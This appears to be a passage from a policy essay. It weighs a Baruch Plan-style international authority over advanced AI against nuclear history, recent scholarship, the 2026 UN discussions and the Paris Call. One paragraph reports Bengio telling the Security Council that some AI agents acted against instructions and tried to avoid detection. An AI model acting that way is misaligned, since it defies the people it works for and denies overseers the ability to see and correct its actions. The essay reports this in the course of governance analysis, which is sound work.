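Scientists had great influence over the 1946 proposals but little over what politicians did with them. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, nobody could have written the Acheson–Lilienthal Report without a scientist, and Oppenheimer had to teach the other committee members how atomic energy worked. But when Truman gave the plan to Baruch, the scientists were unprepared and found no effective response. The diplomat George Kennan reported after meeting some of them that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise technical experts to spend time finding political allies, even if that leaves less time for research. Guerreschi asked Bengio, Hinton and Sutskever to help write a new Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which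 is the kind of work scientists did well in 1946.

Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that the veto mattered as much as Baruch thought. They argue that if the system had broken down, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war, which a Security Council vote could neither create nor prevent. This is another reason to doubt Guerreschi's explanation of why the plan failed.

They are careful not to conclude too much from one episode, because a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions, and putting less weight on the plan's failure. This advice applies equally to critics who treat the failure as proof that no such plan could succeed.

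### What other researchers have taken from the plan

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large journal databases, a preprint server and the web, and followed up the citations in the papers found. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI, draw explicitly and closely on a nuclear case or theory, and make a recommendation. Hatz finds the comparison useful, but these criteria probably excluded works by many of the people who think it is useless.

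Hatz reports that researchers "tend to draw cautionary lessons" from the Baruch Plan, but cites only two works, Zaidi and Dafoe's study and a 2025 RAND report by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, so the claim describes a small group of specialists. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

The clearest exception is Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager, who, according to Hatz, explicitly revive the idea of international control from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They accept that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty and that there is no modern precedent for this, but think emerging technologies may require something on that scale. They also describe a milder arrangement, "NPT+", in which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the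 benefits.

Hatz sees one benefit in failed plans. Because serious people once proposed an international monopoly over atomic energy, proposing one for AI sounds less absurd. This is a fair defence of using Baruch's name, but the precedent only helps to start a discussion. Hatz also notes that earlier studies often looked at the 1940s, while recent ones more often look at the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control. Researchers were therefore moving away from the Baruch period at about the time the Coalition adopted the name.

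Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more worried about AI than most writers in this literature, but they still do not recommend a monopoly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), they argue that a race between the United States and China could end with one side overtaken, with a war, or with humanity losing control of AI. They mention proposals modelled on the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans, but say only that these face "some of the same obstacles" as the control of atomic energy. They refer readers to earlier work on those obstacles, including the RAND report and Zaidi and Dafoe's list of differences between AI and nuclear technology.

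Two of their other arguments partly fill the gap. They doubt that states would accept the amount of monitoring needed to restrict AI, and they point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Rivals would therefore disagree about who was ahead and what each was giving up.

Rendall and colleagues prefer joint research on safety. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been disastrous for Americans too. The same logic should apply to AI, since no country gains if its rival loses control of its AI. But Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing more complex safety technologies requires close technical co-operation and considerable trust, because explaining them can expose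 sensitive information. Countries would also be free to ignore the safety research they received. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, which is one of the better arguments for having only one developer.

### Copies, algorithms and companies

According to Hatz, critics of an "IAEA for AI" often object that AI is software, which is harder to monitor and control than nuclear material.

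Bengio gives the best reply, which is to control the chips. Hatz cites 2024 work by Sastry and colleagues that builds a whole approach on this, while admitting that chips emit no radiation for a detector to find and that releasing a finished model has no close nuclear parallel. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past arms treaties if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. These replies work for a dangerous model that nobody has built yet. Once copies of one are circulating, an authority that controls chips can make the model harder to run on a large scale but cannot recover it.

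Better algorithms also weaken any limit on hardware. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to develop superintelligence on widely available machines. MIRI cites a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a treaty limit initially set a hundred times below the dangerous level would have no margin left in a little over four years.

An authority could keep lowering its limit, but eventually it would be regulating ordinary computers. It would do better if it also did the leading research, as the consultants of 1946 wanted, because fewer outsiders would then be looking for methods that made its limits obsolete. Ownership has this advantage over a treaty that relies on inspectors, but it would only delay the problem. The 1946 plan had a similar weakness, since "denaturing" reactor fuel turned out to be technically impossible, as Zaidi and Dafoe point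 out.

International ownership would also require taking the technology from its current owners. In the 1940s, governments funded and controlled nuclear technology. Private companies do most of the work on AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. That expectation seems too strong, because the companies need chips, electricity and permission to operate, and a government can withhold all three.

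The more serious problem is the economic cost of handing advanced AI to an international body. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, AI is already a major economic technology in use around the world, whereas the economic value of atomic energy in 1946 was unclear. Truman was offering to give up a weapon and some future power stations, but an American president would now be giving up an existing industry. The best reply is that the international body could take over only the most dangerous part of the industry, as Miotti and Wasil proposed with MAGIC, and leave the rest in private hands. Ordinary users would lose little at first, but the companies would lose the prospect of better models, which their investors are paying for.

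### Locking in the leader's advantage

Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from 1946 that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how the Baruch Plan would have done this. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, so Moscow would have had to reveal secrets before Washington revealed any. The United States would have given up little in the early stages and could have abandoned the process partway through with little loss. Baruch's plan in effect gave his own country what Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto", even though he had objected strongly to another veto.

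The objection concerns the order of steps, which governments can change. Two earlier American plans were more generous than Baruch's. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed exchanging basic science first, then gradually introducing inspection while sharing more sensitive information, and finally converting the bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department version that December let the parties begin one stage before finishing the last, so a dispute over one stage need not have stopped the whole process. An AI treaty could begin in the same way, with the leading country sharing something useful and both sides accepting inspectors on the same day.

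Boudreaux and colleagues would probably reply that good sequencing is not enough. In Hatz's summary, they argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

Waiting for a stalemate before seeking limits on AI could be a mistake. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and that AI has no obvious equivalent point. If more capability always brings more advantage, the two countries might never reach the kind of stalemate that made nuclear limits acceptable. This is a reason to seek an agreement earlier, but it also means that each side has more to lose by agreeing.

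### The danger of the authority itself

A body with a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world could abuse it. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States should win the AI race and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength, partly because he feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. The same reasoning applies to an international monopoly, whose directors would be further removed from any electorate.

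The usual reply is that somebody will have the power anyway, and that many governments watching each other are safer than one. This is partly reasonable, but it depends on the other governments being able to stop the authority once it has systems far more capable than theirs. A better reply is to deny the authority those systems, because an organisation that may only prevent people from building superintelligence has much less power to abuse than one that may build it. MIRI's draft, which has no international laboratory, is safer on this point than Guerreschi's Lab, which he thought might one day release a superintelligence of its own.

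Even an authority that could only forbid things would need extensive surveillance of data centres, and perhaps of researchers. The objection therefore remains, but it becomes a concern about surveillance, which democracies have some experience of handling through courts, warrants and published rules. None of the Baruch proposals for AI sets out how these safeguards would work.

### Hostility on the American right

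The Coalition needs the support of a Republican president, and much of his party distrusts international bodies. Kyrylenko (2026) expressed this distrust in the headline of *The "Rogue AI" Scare*, a September article in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, by asking whether the alarm about uncontrollable AI is a threat, hype or a "New Globalist Push". "Globalist" is a hostile word for people who want to move power from nations to international institutions, which a Baruch Plan for AI would do openly.

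A detailed conservative case against an authority with Baruch's powers is harder to find, perhaps because the proposal is not yet prominent enough to attract one. The Trump administration objects to international controls of any kind, so it is unlikely to accept the most demanding version. When the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Trump took a similar position to the US one at the Council when he met Xi in Shenzhen in November.

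The right is divided on this. RealClearWire, Townhall and the America First Policy Institute have all published arguments for some kind of deal with China, and a deal between two presidents offends nationalists less than a world body does. That would help explain the Coalition's move from an assembly in Geneva to a treaty led by Trump and Xi. But the treaty is more likely to be criticized as globalist the closer it comes to the international authority Baruch proposed.

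The serious argument behind the slogan is that American voters can remove a president but not the board of an international agency. Supporters can answer that the Senate would have to approve the treaty, and that the original plan came from an American president who chose Bernard Baruch as his delegate because senators trusted Baruch. But Senate approval at the start would not give voters control over what the agency did twenty years later.

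### What the United Nations heard

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, both mainly for discussion and advice. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first two-day session in Geneva in July, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report on the same day and warned that safeguards were not keeping up with the technology.

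On 16 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made an argument close to the advocates' own. Responding to calls for a pause from some people in the industry, he said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and uneven. "We need more than good intentions," he said, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). For much the same reason, the consultants of 1946 had rejected a bare promise not to build bombs. Guterres did not propose an owner for the technology or a penalty for breaking a promise.

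A week later the heads of AI companies addressed the Security Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes them as pleading for controls on their own technology. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports more modest requests. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and fast reporting of incidents. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification. Neither man is reported to have asked for an authority that would take over his company's work.

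Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, told the Council that some AI agents had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He wanted a shared definition of an AI incident, a common reporting system and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, he also called for licences for the most advanced AI, whereas Baruch had reserved licensing for the less dangerous activities. The reported requests do not include a Baruch Plan, although Bengio was the person on Guerreschi's list best placed to put one before the United Nations.

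### The Paris Call and Guterres's appeal

Governments, companies and civil-society groups signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and four civil-society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Neither source lists the United States or China.

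The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also want faster warnings about serious incidents, and the governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The developers make the most concrete promise, committing to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance. On new international arrangements, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

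The declaration states that "no actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization," can manage all these risks alone. This almost reads as a rejection of Baruch's idea, though it was probably not written with him in mind.

The word "verification" appears in the list of urgent priorities in the Dutch version of the text and in the French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the same list in the Canadian version. The complete Dutch text gives no procedure for one government to check another. CeSIA, a French AI-safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), in almost the same words Baruch had used to ask for them eighty years earlier.

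Two weeks later, on 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged UN member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

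The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because "we acted to hold their makers to account". His model was the regulation of nuclear power, in which private and national operators answer to a regulator, whereas Baruch wanted to replace the operators.

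The table compares these two initiatives with the treaty that the Coalition has asked for in its 2026 appeals.

| | The Coalition's treaty | Paris Call | Guterres's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The United States and China lead | Nine governments by 10 November, without the United States or China | UN member states |
| What it forbids | Superintelligence | No type or level of AI | Not settled |
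| International ownership | Not mentioned, though part of the 2024 plan | None | None proposed |
| Who checks | Not specified | National authorities and independent evaluators | Independent oversight, not yet designed |
| Penalties | None named | None | None proposed |

As the last row shows, nobody in the table has named a penalty, which suggests that the Coalition and the diplomats are closer than their language implies. They differ most on the ban. The governments in Paris agreed to test and report on increasingly powerful models, which assumes that companies will keep building them.

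The Barbados summit also showed that a monopoly might be unpopular with smaller countries. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants asked for regional pools of advanced chips that poorer countries could share. They also sought support for an initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control. A Baruch-style authority could offer these countries computing time, as Guerreschi proposed, but it could not let them build whatever AI they liked.

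None of these declarations or reported speeches names Baruch or proposes the kind of authority he did. The Coalition has not reported an endorsement from any government, though it would have every reason to advertise one. In Washington, the main initiative of the autumn was an agreement that Trump reached with company executives in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

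Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so he will not be in office to see whether governments meet his deadline. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking to officials near retirement for bold proposals, because they can seek a legacy at little personal risk. Their example is Henry Stimson, who argued for an atomic agreement with Moscow at a cabinet meeting in September 1945, just before he retired as Secretary of War and left the remaining officials to decide what to do with the idea.
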